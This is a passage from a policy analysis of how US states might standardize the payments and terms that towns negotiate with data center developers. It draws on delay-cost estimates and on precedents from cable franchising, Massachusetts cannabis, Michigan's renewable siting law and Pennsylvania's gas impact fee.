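where *P* is the payment per MW, *c* is what a month of delay costs the developer per MW, and *m* is the number of months that cost as much as the payment. If the developer would have paid something anyway, *P* is only the increase.

STL Partners' *Delays in data centre construction cost developers nearly USD15mn per month* (2025) estimates that delay costs up to $14.2 million a month for a typical 60 MW data center in the United States, or about $237,000 per MW. In the same scenario, a three-month delay cuts the project's annual return from 17.1% to 12.6%. Kaizen's *The $14.2 million question* breaks the monthly figure into $10.8 million of lost lease revenue, $2.2 million of extra labor and overhead, and $1.2 million of penalties for missing service commitments. Lost lease revenue, about $180,000 per MW a month, is the better measure for a delay in approvals because the developer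 hasn't yet hired construction crews. A newsletter, occamedge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, gives a similar figure of about $150,000, based on published leases.

| Cost of delay | Per MW per month | Months equal to $200,000 per MW | Months equal to $1 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL Partners, all costs | $237,000 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Kaizen, lease revenue only | $180,000 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
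| occamedge | $150,000 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| One-third of lease revenue | $60,000 | 3.3 | 16.7 |

Lancaster's payment comes to $200,000 per MW at the site's initial size. If delay costs a developer $180,000 per MW each month, that payment equals about five weeks of delay, and New York's figure of $1 million per MW equals more than five months. A developer that would otherwise have paid Lancaster's rate would need New York's terms to save it about 4.4 months of delay to be as well off.

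These estimates probably overstate the cost. A lease that starts late may also end late, so the developer postpones some of the revenue instead of losing it. The developer also pays for construction later. The bottom row of the table shows how much this could matter, although one-third is only an illustration. STL Partners also had a reason to make delays look expensive. According to its own case study, *IRR-led marketing for data centre vendors*, the white paper behind the $14.2 million figure was the centerpiece of a client's marketing program.

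Shorter negotiations also have to make the data center open sooner, and they may not. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that as many as half of the data center projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, and listed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as causes. If a transformer won't arrive for 18 months, cutting talks with the town from 12 months to 6 saves the developer almost nothing.

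When standard terms save time, a state can set a higher floor without losing the project. In the two-town example, if opening earlier were worth $1.5 million a year to the developer, it would pay up to $8.5 million to be in the state, so a floor of $8 million would no longer drive it away. This assumes that the next state can't offer the same speed.

### Objections to standard terms

A state minimum can become the usual maximum, because a developer can present it as the fair price and a council with little experience may agree. In the two-town example, equally suitable towns would bid down to the $6 million minimum, though without it they would have bid down to $2 million. A town with a better site would gain bargaining power. The town with the substation could ask for at most $5 million when its rival could offer $2 million, but it could ask for up to $9 million once its rival had to charge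 $6 million. The developer would still build there, because the better site is worth $10 million a year to it. The main risk is that officials stop negotiating once they reach the minimum. A state can reduce that risk by publishing the best local contracts beside the minimum. Cable television and energy offer some evidence on how towns behave under common terms.

A single price also suits some sites badly. Coase warned that general rules will apply in some cases where they are "clearly inappropriate", and power grid costs are an example. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) modeled 5,000 MW of new data centers at different places in Texas. Even when planners expanded power plants, storage and transmission together, the investment needed was $137 million a year at Austin (about $27,000 per MW) and $252 million a year at Childress, a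 small town in the Panhandle (about $50,000 per MW).

The best reply is to standardize fewer terms. A state can set a minimum payment per MW, charge grid costs separately at their actual level, and leave buffers, truck routes and similar matters to the town. Oates's conditions roughly imply this division, because towns competing for data centers would otherwise bid down the payment, while the local matters differ from site to site.

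Projects also differ, which is harder to fix. A developer willing to pay at most $4 million a year to locate in the state would go elsewhere if the floor were $6 million, even though its host could have come out up to $2 million ahead. The state could set a lower floor for poor areas. According to Microeconomic Insights, the European Union has a similar exception, allowing only its most distressed places to offer discretionary subsidies. But the exempt towns could then underbid each other, so they would need a floor too.

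Companies can lobby a state as well as a town, and one success in the legislature could affect every town. Coase made a similar point about zoning rules, which fallible officials write under political pressure. Elections can also distort a state's judgment. Slattery found that states whose governors face re-election will pay more for a manufacturing plant. But Miklian cites research showing that business has the most influence when the public isn't watching closely, and many local decisions get little coverage. By the month a data center project first appeared in his records, journalists had reported on it in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets, but in only 40% of those with fewer. The public is more likely to notice a fight over a statewide bill. Lobbying also does less damage when the state sets minimum terms rather than maximum ones, because a town can still ask for more.

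A floor in one state can't end competition between states. Slattery doubts that states could sustain a truce on subsidies, because a truce would affect them so differently. When she simulated a ban on subsidies, New York, California, Texas and Virginia kept all their firms or gained some, while many states in the Midwest and South lost most of the firms they had attracted with subsidies. Her data cover firms in general and end in 2017, so they don't show how mobile today's data centers are. But her results suggest that a state with strong advantages can charge much more than one that relies on tax breaks.

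A state's limit also depends on what its rivals offer. If the next state in the example were giving the developer $3 million a year in tax breaks and then stopped, the developer would pay up to $10 million to avoid moving there. About two dozen of the 38 states with tax incentives for data centers were considering rolling them back in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). If states instead entered an all-out subsidy war, real income would fall by an estimated average of 1.1% (Ferrari and Ossa, 2023).

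A state that sets its minimum terms too high may also lose less than the size of the investment suggests. Slattery and Zidar found that places that won a subsidized firm gained about 1,500 jobs in its industry, but found no strong evidence of wider local growth. Data centers bring far fewer permanent jobs. El Paso's incentives for Meta could reach $550 million against a target of 50 jobs, or $11 million per job, while the average deal in Slattery's data cost about $107,000 per promised job. For most towns, the main loss would be the project's tax revenue, minus whatever they would have given away to win it.

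## Have statewide terms worked in other industries?

Statewide terms for data centers are too new to have much of a record, but states have replaced or limited town-by-town deals in other industries. Economists have measured the results best for cable television. There is less data on cannabis shops, solar farms and gas wells, but in some ways they are more like data centers, because towns had to decide what they wanted in return for hosting a business that some residents opposed.

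### Cable television

Before 2005, a cable television company in all but four states had to negotiate a franchise with each municipality it wanted to serve. A franchise is a contract that lets a company run its wires through a town. Towns usually charged 5% of the company's revenue. They could also require it to carry public-access channels, connect public buildings and offer service to the whole town by a set date. The last requirement was hard on a second company, which had to wire every street while competing with one that already had.

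Few towns got a second cable company. Bagchi and Sivadasan (2017), in *Barriers to Entry and Competitive Behavior*, cite a 2005 federal report that counted 32,510 communities without competing wired services and only about 400 with them. Laying a second set of cables is expensive, so many towns might have had one company anyway. But the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates cable nationally, concluded in 2006 that local franchising was an unreasonable barrier to new companies in many places. Negotiations had no time limit, and some towns got around the 5% cap on fees by demanding payments in kind.

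Texas passed the first of the new statewide cable franchising laws in September 2005, and 18 other states followed by the end of 2008. California's law passed in September 2006 (Parker, *Statewide cable franchising*) and took effect in 2007 (Bagchi and Sivadasan). The laws let a company get one franchise from the state and serve any community in it. Most states set a newcomer's fee equal to the existing company's, usually capped at 5% of revenue, so towns kept their main payment. They mostly lost the power to make a newcomer wire the whole town. The phone companies Verizon and AT&T, which wanted to sell television, lobbied for the laws, and the cable companies lobbied against them.

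Bagchi and Sivadasan compared price changes in the 19 states with those elsewhere over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Their data cover about 30,000 communities a year from 2004 to 2010. The average price of "Basic" service, the cheapest package, rose from $18.23 to $19.51 a month in the states that changed their laws, and from $17.77 to $20.35 in those that didn't. After adjusting for factors such as income and population density, they estimate that the laws lowered the Basic price by 5.5% to 6.8%, or a little over $1 a month. They found no significant effect on the price of the larger "Expanded Basic" package, which 77% of subscribers bought.

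The laws also attracted competitors. By 2010, a second cable company or one of the two phone companies had entered 39.1% of communities in states with new laws, compared with 25.8% in states without them. The adjusted difference is between 8 and 14 percentage points, depending on when the phone companies arrived. This range is rough because Bagchi and Sivadasan knew only which counties the phone companies served in 2010. Prices fell by 6.6% even in communities that no competitor had entered, probably because the existing companies were trying to keep competitors out.

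These price results are fairly convincing. Prices in the two groups of states had been moving together before the laws passed, and electricity prices, which the laws shouldn't have affected, showed no similar fall. The main weakness is that the prices came from an industry directory that often failed to update its entries, though the result held up in several tests designed to deal with this. The wires that carry cable television also carry internet service, and an earlier study by the economists Bohanon and Hicks found that the laws also increased the number of broadband subscribers, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Cable franchise deregulation and broadband deployment* (2010).

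Cable is good evidence that standard terms can bring in companies that local negotiations had kept out. The effect would probably be smaller for data centers. A cable company needs franchises from many towns to build one network, so a single state franchise can replace hundreds of negotiations. A data center developer needs only one site, and would still have to arrange its land, water and power. Residents also gained directly from a second cable company, while most of a data center's customers live elsewhere. And towns weren't underbidding each other to attract cable companies, so we can't learn from cable whether a minimum payment would stop towns from doing that.

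### Cannabis in Massachusetts

Massachusetts also protected businesses from towns, but its first limit on them didn't work. Voters legalized recreational cannabis in November 2016. A 2017 law required a cannabis business to sign a host community agreement with its town before it could get a state license, so a town could block a business by refusing to sign.

The 2017 law tried to limit what towns could charge for signing an agreement. It allowed a "community impact fee" of up to 3% of sales for up to five years, and the fee had to be reasonably related to the costs that the business imposed on the town. Many towns charged the full 3% without documenting any costs. Some also asked for donations or fixed yearly payments, much as towns had asked cable companies for payments in kind. The state's Cannabis Control Commission said it had no authority to police the agreements. In the worst case,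 a federal jury in 2021 convicted Jasiel Correia, a former mayor of Fall River, of extorting cannabis businesses that needed his approval.

The legislature tightened the rules in Chapter 180 of the Acts of 2022, signed on August 11. The law kept the 3% maximum, but towns must now document the costs behind the fee and can't collect it after a business's eighth year of operation. The law also bans other payments as a condition of the agreement and requires the commission to review each contract. Suppose a shop sells $5 million of cannabis a year and costs its town $20,000 in extra policing. Before the reform, many towns would have charged the full 3%, or $150,000. Now the town can charge $20,000. It can still collect a separate local sales tax of up to 3%.

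The main lesson is that limits on fees need enforcement. The 2017 law already tied the fee to costs, but no agency checked the contracts, and businesses that needed a town's signature were in a poor position to complain. A state that caps what towns can ask of data centers would need to define which payments count and assign someone to review them.

Data center developers are otherwise in a very different bargaining position from cannabis applicants. Many of those applicants were small firms that couldn't open without a particular town's consent, while a large data center developer can often negotiate with several towns at once. A Massachusetts-style cap, which limits payments to the town's costs, would also be a bad deal for a town hosting a data center. In the earlier example of two towns, hosting cost $2 million a year and the developer would have paid up to $7 million. The cap would limit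 the payment to $2 million and give the developer the entire $5 million gain.

### Michigan's wind and solar law

A Michigan law limited what towns could demand of wind and solar developers but guaranteed the towns a payment. Before the law, Michigan had "a pretty fragmented siting environment", Michigan State University researcher Mary Reilly says in Groundwork Center's *The shifting landscape of siting solar and wind in Michigan* (2026). Dozens of townships had effectively halted renewable energy projects through moratoria and other severe zoning restrictions, according to Columbia Law School.

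Michigan's Public Act 233, which Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed in November 2023, took effect a year later. It applies to solar farms of at least 50 MW, wind farms of at least 100 MW and large batteries. Under the act (Michigan Legislature, *Act No. 233*, 2023), a town can keep the first decision on each project by adopting a "compatible" ordinance, one no more restrictive than the state's standards. It then has 120 days to decide, or up to 240 if the developer agrees. If the town misses the deadline or refuses a project that meets the standards, the developer can apply to the Michigan Public Service Commission, which must decide within a year of receiving a complete application. If a town has no compatible ordinance, the developer can go to the commission without applying locally first. A town with a moratorium on energy projects counts as having no compatible ordinance.

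The state's standards therefore limit how strict local rules can be. A solar farm must be at least 300 feet from a neighbor's house, its panels can be no more than 25 feet high, and its noise at the nearest neighboring home can average no more than 55 decibels over an hour. A town with a compatible ordinance can't add rules on other subjects, as the state Court of Appeals confirmed in May 2026. Existing ordinances "always have some provision that's outside the definition" of a compatible one, such as a rule about planting trees around a solar farm, the researcher Sarah Mills told Inside Climate News in *A New Michigan Law Countering Local Opposition to Renewable Energy*.

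The act also protects developers against hold-up. If the commission approves a project, local zoning adopted after the developer applied can't affect it. The developer must sign a host community agreement with each affected local government, but a town can't stop the project by refusing. If good-faith negotiations fail, the developer can sign with a local community organization instead, for at least as much money.

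The required payment is $2,000 per MW, due when the project starts operating. The Michigan Townships Association says it is a one-time payment. The developer must also give each local government up to $75,000, and no more than $150,000 in total, toward the cost of taking part in the commission's case.

This created an odd incentive, because a town could earn the $2,000 by leaving the decision to the state. Michigan's environmental department (EGLE) offers a grant of up to $5,000 per MW for projects that get permits locally. In a presentation, EGLE (2025) explained that the grant gives towns extra revenue whichever route a developer takes. It also expected many developers to avoid the commission's slow and expensive process as long as the local ordinance was workable. A workable ordinance needn't meet the act's strict definition of compatible, so in practice a developer can use a compatible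 ordinance, an ordinary local one or the state process.

So far there are few results to measure. The commission approved its first project under the act, a 90 MW solar farm called Acceleration Solar that spans three townships in Ingham County, on August 27, 2026, 21 months after the law took effect. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves siting settlement on Ingham County solar project* (2026), the townships, the developer and the commission's staff agreed to a settlement. It includes payments of at least $2,000 per MW, or $180,000, plus money for the townships' legal expenses, drain maintenance and fire services. The townships also got screening with plants, the kind of condition that can disqualify a local ordinance. They still negotiated the details of their site, but in a state proceeding with a minimum payment already guaranteed.

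Elsewhere, towns have kept refusing projects. Carpenter (2026) reported in *Some green energy projects struggle in Michigan amid local opposition* that the planning commission in Fayette Township voted 4 to 0 in June 2026 against a 140 MW solar farm from Ranger Power, the company behind Acceleration Solar. Carpenter also counted 25 large wind and solar projects that had started operating in Michigan since 2023. None of them can have used the state process, because it hadn't approved anything yet. Some towns may have approved projects because they knew the developer could go to the state, but the count alone doesn't show whether this happened.

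Lawsuits have also delayed the certainty that developers were supposed to get. In November 2024, 72 townships and seven counties challenged the commission's rules for applying the act. The Court of Appeals upheld most of the rules on May 7, 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *Michigan Court of Appeals Decision Largely Upholds Michigan PSC’s Renewable Energy Siting Process* (2026). But the court rejected the commission's view that only local governments with zoning power count as "affected". The act appears to require $2,000 per MW for each affected local government, so a county and a township covering the same land might both be owed the money.

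Accounts differ on what the Michigan Supreme Court did next. Jackson (2026), in *Michigan Supreme Court upholds renewable energy law over townships' challenge*, reported on November 20 that the court had declined the townships' appeal. Advanced Energy United, an industry group that supported the rules in court, describes a broader ruling in *Defending Michigan's siting and permitting reforms against legislative, regulatory, and legal attacks* (2026). It says the court agreed with the commission about which local governments count and will hear arguments on the remaining issues in January 2027. Zeeland Township is arguing in a separate case that the act itself is unconstitutional, according to Leach (2026), in *State high court ruling reshapes solar battle as Zeeland Twp. lawsuit returns*.

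The act has also survived attempts to repeal it. Opponents failed to collect enough signatures to put a repeal on the 2024 ballot, and a later bill to repeal part of it passed the state House but had no chance of passing the Senate, according to Advanced Energy United.

Of the four cases, solar farms are probably the closest to data centers. Both are large projects on one site that serve customers elsewhere and need few permanent workers. The biggest difference is that a solar farm doesn't use much water or put a heavy load on the local grid, so a state can write a fairly short list of standards for it.

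### Byron and New York's siting office

Michigan's payment looks very small beside the solar deal in Byron, New York, which Columbia Law School estimates at almost $25 million over 20 years. That is about $4,500 per MW each year for the 280 MW project.

Byron got this money even though New York decides permits for large solar farms at the state level. The state created its Office of Renewable Energy Siting in April 2020 to speed up an older state process. The office handles wind and solar projects of 25 MW or more and must generally decide within a year of receiving a complete application. It applies local law by default, but can waive a local rule that it finds unreasonably burdensome given the state's climate targets. This gives towns more freedom to set strict rules than Michigan's ceiling does, since their rules stand unless the office waives them. New York's utility regulator also requires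 new solar farms that go through this process to fund credits on local residents' electricity bills, at $500 per MW a year for ten years.

| Terms | Payment per MW | Total for a 280 MW solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, state permit | $2,000 once | $560,000 |
| Michigan, local permit | State grant of up to $5,000 | Up to $1.4 million |
| New York, bill credits | $500 a year for 10 years | $1.4 million |
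| Byron's agreement | About $4,500 a year for 20 years | Almost $25 million |

Byron's total is about 45 times what Michigan requires. If the money is spread evenly over 20 years and discounted at 5% a year, it is worth about $15.6 million, which is still 28 times Michigan's requirement. The comparison overstates Byron's advantage, because Michigan towns also collect property tax from solar farms, while payments negotiated in New York often replace some of that tax. Columbia Law School chose Byron as an example of how well a town can do, so other New York towns may have received much less.

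Even so, a gap this large shows that a small town can negotiate a large payment without having the final say over the permit, and that a statewide minimum can be worth little if the legislature sets it low. The Ingham County settlement fits the worry that a minimum becomes the usual price. The townships won several extra payments, but the commission announced a per-MW amount of "at least" the $2,000 in the act. A state that copied this figure for data centers would guarantee the host of a 100 MW site $200,000, or 1% of what Lancaster negotiated for a site that size.

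### Pennsylvania's gas wells

Pennsylvania's Act 13, which Governor Tom Corbett signed in February 2012, set a much more substantial statewide payment for shale gas and tied it to a zoning rule that the courts later struck down. Companies had been drilling thousands of wells into the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation under much of the state. Local zoning rules varied, and drillers paid no dedicated statewide charge for the effects on roads, water and emergency services. The act was meant to address both problems.

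The act created an annual impact fee on each shale gas well. The fee is highest in the well's first year, when it was originally between $40,000 and $60,000 depending on the price of gas, and it falls as the well ages. Counties decide whether to impose the fee, though their municipalities can require them to. The state sets the amount, so a township doesn't have to negotiate with a driller to get its share.

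State agencies and conservation districts first receive fixed sums from the revenue. Of every $100 left, $40 goes to a state fund for environmental and infrastructure projects across Pennsylvania. The other $60 stays in the gas-producing areas, with $21.60 for counties that have wells, $22.20 for the municipalities with wells, and $16.20 divided among municipalities across those counties. A township can therefore receive money for truck traffic from wells next door. Byron's agreement and the Lancaster contract have no comparable formula for neighboring towns.

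The fee raised about $204 million for 2011, its first year, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, which collects it. Revenue later ranged from about $146 million for 2020 to about $279 million for 2022, because it depends on gas prices and the number of new wells. These swings make it hard for a township to build a regular budget around the money.

The fee didn't end drilling. Federal figures show that Pennsylvania's gas production more than tripled between 2012 and 2021. Production might have grown even faster without the fee, but drillers have to go where the gas is, so they could do little to avoid it. Data center developers have more choice of location, so a state would start losing them at a lower fee.

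The zoning part of Act 13 required municipalities to allow drilling in every kind of district, including residential ones, subject to minimum distances from buildings. A municipality whose ordinance broke the rules could lose its share of the impact fee. Robinson Township and several other municipalities sued. On December 19, 2013, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the statewide zoning rules by 4 votes to 2 in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth*.

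The four justices in the majority gave two different reasons. Chief Justice Ronald Castille, writing for three of them, relied on the Environmental Rights Amendment in the state constitution, which gives people a right to clean air and pure water and makes the state a trustee of public natural resources. He objected that the act forced industrial activity into every type of neighborhood and left some communities with much heavier burdens than others. Justice Max Baer relied on due process. He reasoned that zoning is supposed to separate incompatible uses, and that the state couldn't make towns ignore each neighborhood's character and its residents' property rights when zoning.

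None of these objections applied to the fee, which was in a separate chapter of the act and affected what drillers paid without deciding where they could drill. The state could therefore keep collecting it after the court struck down the zoning rules. Other state constitutions set different limits, but Pennsylvania shows that a legislature can standardize the payment while leaving towns to decide which districts are suitable. A legislature that does this should write the payment and zoning provisions so that either can operate without the other.

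## What would the statewide terms for data centers say?

Pennsylvania requires gas drillers to pay its impact fee. New York wants a much larger payment from data center developers, but the payment is voluntary. On September 15, 2026, New York's economic development agency, Empire State Development, recommended that local governments seek community investments of at least $1 million for every MW of "utility demand", the power a new data center would draw from the electric utility.

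New Jersey has passed laws on data centers' power costs and construction wages, and it gives towns advice on most other terms. A Colorado bill would have made many more terms binding, but it failed in 2026. A developer must obey a state law wherever it builds in the state, but it can ignore the state's advice to towns unless a town gets the recommended terms into a contract. States can also attach terms to financial aid, which a developer can avoid by turning down the aid.

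### New York's $1 million per megawatt

Governor Kathy Hochul asked for the framework in the same July 2026 order that paused state permits for large data centers. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026) describes the framework as a template that towns can modify, and the $1 million per megawatt as neither a tax nor a mandatory fee, so a town can ask for more or accept less.

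The figure is a total for the whole project, not a yearly charge. For a 50 MW data center, the state recommends $50 million. The town and the developer negotiate when and how the developer pays.

Stream Data Centers once proposed a 500 MW site in Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester, at a cost of $11.2 billion, according to Food & Water Watch, a campaign group critical of data centers. At $1 million per MW, the recommended payment would have been $500 million, or about 4.5% of the investment. The company promised 125 permanent jobs paying an average of $88,461, or about $11 million a year in total, so the payment would have equaled about 45 years of those wages.

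The payment's value to the town depends heavily on timing. If the developer paid $25 million a year for 20 years, the $500 million would be worth about $312 million at the start, or about $620,000 per MW, using the same 5% discount rate as for Cedar Rapids. A town that agreed on the total but not the dates could therefore lose more than a third of the value. At Kaizen's estimate of $180,000 in rent per MW each month, a 500 MW site would bring in about $1.08 billion a year. The annual payment would be 2.3% of that, a fairly small cost for the developer.

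Basing the payment on "utility demand" could also cause disputes. A 500 MW data center that generated 200 MW with its own gas turbines might draw only 300 MW from the utility, and its developer could offer $300 million instead of $500 million. The neighbors would still have to live with the turbines. A town can avoid this by basing the payment on all the power the site can use, whatever the source.

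Payments under Lancaster's contract don't rise with the site's power use. New York's approach fixes this problem because Empire State Development suggests that towns ask for additional commitments if a data center expands or needs more from public infrastructure.

The recommended amount is far above what towns have been getting. Lancaster's payment is $200,000 per MW at the site's initial size, and Google's in Cedar Rapids is at most $138,000 per MW. *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), by the law firm Hodgson Russ, also describes the sums as significantly higher than those in typical host community agreements. The proposal could bring New York towns more than $9 billion, according to *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* (Morales, 2026). That total implies more than 9,000 MW of new data centers, and assumes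 that developers build all of them and every town gets the full amount.

Empire State Development published an outline in July and asked for comments. *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* (Ward, 2026) reports that the outline recommended $1 million per MW, while the September document recommends "at least" that much. The lawyers at Hodgson Russ had been unsure whether the state would write the framework into its regulations, but the final version is voluntary.

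### What the money is for

Towns can put the payments into a fund they run. Empire State Development suggests spending the money on roads, water and sewer systems, parks, public transit, housing, job training, schools, child care, broadband, public safety, community institutions and small businesses.

Reinvent Albany, a New York watchdog group, had asked for a much shorter list. In *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), it argued that developers should pay for lasting projects that address a data center's own effects, such as work on the power grid or a wastewater plant. It opposed spending on school programs and child care because data centers don't create the need for them. It also opposed checks to residents, which don't benefit people who move in later.

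Reinvent Albany's main worry is that these payments buy political support. In its view, a company gets subsidies from taxpayers and gives some of the money to local groups, and officials then judge the project by what they can get now instead of by its long-term benefits. Reinvent Albany prefers the approach New York City's transit authority took when it introduced a toll on driving into central Manhattan. The authority committed $105 million to offset possible harm in the Bronx, and it reimburses city agencies for expanding existing programs.

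The state kept schools and child care on the list of eligible uses. The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), a letter that 46 other organizations signed, had asked the state to add heat pumps, rooftop solar panels, home batteries and other residential energy upgrades.

Reinvent Albany's rule would make it harder to buy approval, but a town could struggle to follow it with payments of $1 million per MW. In Genesee County, which has about 58,000 people, $500 million would be roughly $8,600 per person, and repairing the roads and equipping the fire department might cost much less. Some harms, such as the loss of a rural view, have no engineering solution, and residents may reasonably prefer something else in return. But a broad list carries a risk that Reinvent Albany's wouldn't remove either, because the town must maintain what the developer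 pays for, such as a new park. Morales reports that the state advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and for the possibility that a company abandons its site.

### New York's other terms

In the framework, the state also encourages developers to address a data center's water use, noise, lighting, landscaping and building design, according to BK Reader's *New York Unveils Data Center Investment Framework* (2026). The state encourages towns to look for vacant or underused properties that a data center could reuse.

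For workers, the July outline called for local hiring, apprenticeships, labor agreements and prevailing wages (the standard wages for each trade in an area). Hope Knight, the president of Empire State Development, has said that data centers use a lot of power but create fewer permanent jobs than factories. Most of the benefit to workers would therefore come during construction.

The state recommends that each data center publish an annual report on its jobs, water and electricity use, environmental effects and payments into the community fund. It also advises officials to be wary of nondisclosure agreements and to limit any they sign to trade secrets and similar commercial information that New York's public records law already exempts. Under this advice, the developer in Rapides Parish would have struggled to justify its refusal to release an environmental study.

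Empire State Development also planned to include a sample agreement between a developer and a host community. A small town's lawyer could use it as a list of subjects to raise, but officials would still have to fill in the details for their own site. The state advises officials to choose their priorities before negotiating and to involve residents in a public process.

New York's framework should help most with unequal information. A town that receives an offer of $100,000 per MW can now point to a published figure ten times as high. But the figure is only advice, so it doesn't stop towns from underbidding each other on the payment or on tax abatements.

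A voluntary figure has one advantage over a legal minimum. If $1 million per MW is too much for a particular site, the town can accept less and keep the project.

### Why a town can't set power costs

Data centers are raising electricity bills in large parts of the United States, as Ward reports. Most towns can do little about this because a state commission usually sets a utility's rates for its whole service area, which may include hundreds of towns. Towns that own their electric utilities are the exception.

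Suppose a utility with one million customers spends $300 million on power lines and substations for a single data center. Ignoring interest, it plans to recover the money by charging the data center $20 million a year for 15 years. If the data center closes after five years, the utility still has $200 million to recover, or $200 from each remaining customer. The host town, with 5,000 customers, would pay $1 million of this, and customers elsewhere would pay the other $199 million.

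The town therefore has little reason to bargain over this risk, even if it could, because any concession on power costs would mostly help other places, while a new fire station would help its own residents. By Oates's reasoning, a higher level of government should handle such effects on neighbors.

New Jersey dealt with power costs in a law that Governor Mikie Sherrill signed on July 7, 2026. According to *Data Centers* (2026), an August 25 notice from the New Jersey Department of Community Affairs to local officials, the law creates a separate class of electricity customer for large data centers. The state's Board of Public Utilities must write rules that keep other customers from subsidizing these data centers. The law also encourages data centers to bring cheaper, clean power to the grid and requires them to cut their demand before a strained grid affects households. In late August, the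 board still had to write the detailed rates, which will determine how well the law protects other customers.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-102* (2026) would have put more of the details in the law itself. It would have barred utilities from connecting a large data center unless the operator paid for its grid costs up front or signed a contract of at least 15 years. Either way, the operator would have had to pay for all the new power plants and lines its site required and a share of the existing system. In the example above, the departing data center would still have owed the last $200 million under a 15-year contract. Payment up front is safer because a company that closes a data center may be bankrupt. The bill would also have banned the discounted rates that utilities offer to attract businesses.

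Paying for grid equipment doesn't fully protect other customers, because a large new buyer can also push up the wholesale price of electricity for every utility buying from the same market. More supply can reduce this effect, and the Colorado bill would have required it. Starting in 2031, an operator would have had to obtain enough renewable electricity to match its data center's entire annual consumption, all from new sources that could deliver it to the local grid. This is much stricter than the clean electricity promise in Lancaster's agreement.

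Colorado's bill also addressed when the renewable electricity is available. For example, a data center might use 100 megawatt-hours in the afternoon and 100 at night, while its operator buys 200 megawatt-hours of solar power, all generated in the afternoon. That would match 100% of its use over the day but only 50% hour by hour, and other power plants would have to run at night. The bill would have required hourly matching at the highest percentage the state's utility commission found feasible. The commission would have had until June 30, 2030, to decide whether that could be 100%.

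A New York state bill, now on hold, would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026).

Another of Colorado's power terms might have stopped projects altogether. Before connecting a data center, a utility had to ensure that its greenhouse gas emissions over the next 15 years wouldn't be higher than forecast without the data center. This could have been very hard for a utility that still burned coal or gas. Developers might then have chosen another state, where the same computers could have caused as much pollution or more.

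### What New Jersey requires and what it recommends

New Jersey's second binding law requires prevailing wages on data centers of 5 MW or more if construction begins on or after March 1, 2026. The threshold is a tenth of the 50 MW in New York's order, so the law covers many projects that aren't hyperscale. It also sets rules on safety training, drug testing and insurance. For data centers of 25 MW or more, the state encourages but doesn't require a project labor agreement, in which a developer and unions settle terms for the whole job before it starts.

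Other terms apply only to developers that want state tax credits. Two programs, Aspire and Emerge, generally require projects costing at least $10 million to have a community benefits agreement with the town or county. The local government must hold a public hearing on the agreement. A committee of residents and community groups then oversees it and publishes a report each year. If the company breaks the agreement, the state can cancel the award or take back some or all of the tax credits.

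This is better enforcement than most towns have, because the committee monitors the company every year and the state can impose a penalty without the town having to sue. But a developer that doesn't need the tax credits can avoid all of it.

New Jersey law doesn't otherwise require towns to seek a community benefits agreement, though the state strongly recommends it. Without negotiating, a town can also pass an ordinance that makes developers pay a fair share of the off-site streets, water pipes, sewers and drains that their projects require. If a data center accounted for 40% of the need for a $10 million water main, the town could require $4 million before approving the site plan. Van Buren Township had to approve any plan that met its ordinance, but a town can still protect itself if its ordinance already includes such charges. The town can't use these charges to pay for a school or a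 fire station.

The town needs an agreement for those. The New Jersey Department of Community Affairs suggests nine kinds of spending, including libraries, child care, broadband and the repair of abandoned buildings. The list matches the July outline of New York's framework almost word for word. The department doesn't suggest an amount per MW, but it warns towns not to start programs that taxpayers will have to support after the data center's money runs out.

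New Jersey gives more attention to what officials should find out before they negotiate. The department recommends that a developer submit its emergency plans and an assessment of its effects on infrastructure with its first application. The town's engineers and emergency services should review these together. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's *General Guidance* draws particular attention to backup generators, stored fuel and large batteries, which can cause fires of a kind that a local fire department has never fought. It strongly encourages towns to make the developer pay for any fire protection improvements the project requires.

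Towns may also have to include other governments in the negotiations, because a county may own the road to the site and a separate authority may own the water pipes. New Jersey suggests that towns score every project on the same scale for its economic benefits, environmental effects, demands on infrastructure and safety risks. A council that does this can explain why it accepted one data center and refused another.

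The state has also set up a help desk for towns, the Municipal Resource Hub. It helps towns compare a proposal with other agreements in New Jersey and offers a template agreement that the Emerge program already uses. Its staff can also help officials understand a developer's forecasts. For water, for example, NJEDA recommends looking at use on the busiest day as well as the average. A data center might average 500,000 gallons a day over the year but need 1.5 million on the hottest day, and the town's pipes have to handle the larger amount.

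This should help the officials interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists, who had mostly learned from informal calls to other towns. But the hub's guidance is general, so a town still needs its own lawyers and engineers.

### Colorado's attempt at binding terms

Colorado's failed bill would have covered new data centers with a peak load above 30 MW. To keep companies from avoiding the law by splitting up a project, it would also have covered data centers with the same owner on one site or adjoining sites if together they exceeded 60 MW. Two adjoining 29 MW data centers with the same owner would still have been exempt, since they total 58 MW, even though a single 31 MW data center would have been covered.

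The bill set minimum requirements. Local governments could have added stricter ones, and they would still have made most decisions about location. The main limit on their power was that no town or county could let a large data center build by right, meaning with automatic approval if it met fixed standards. Under such a rule, Van Buren Township could have refused Google's project or set conditions on it. But a town that wanted data centers could no longer have offered developers the certainty of automatic approval, which many of them want.

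A state department would have published model local codes by June 30, 2027, and reviewed them every five years. The codes would have had to cover zoning, noise, light, air pollution, water and community benefits agreements. Towns would have been free to ignore them, as they are with Pennsylvania's voluntary model ordinance. Model codes could make local rules more uniform, but only if many towns adopt them without major changes.

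Developers would also have had to give the local government a site assessment with each permit application, describing the project's expected water use, air emissions and effects on farmland and historic places. They would have had to explain how they would keep generators and other sources of noise and pollution away from homes, schools and clinics.

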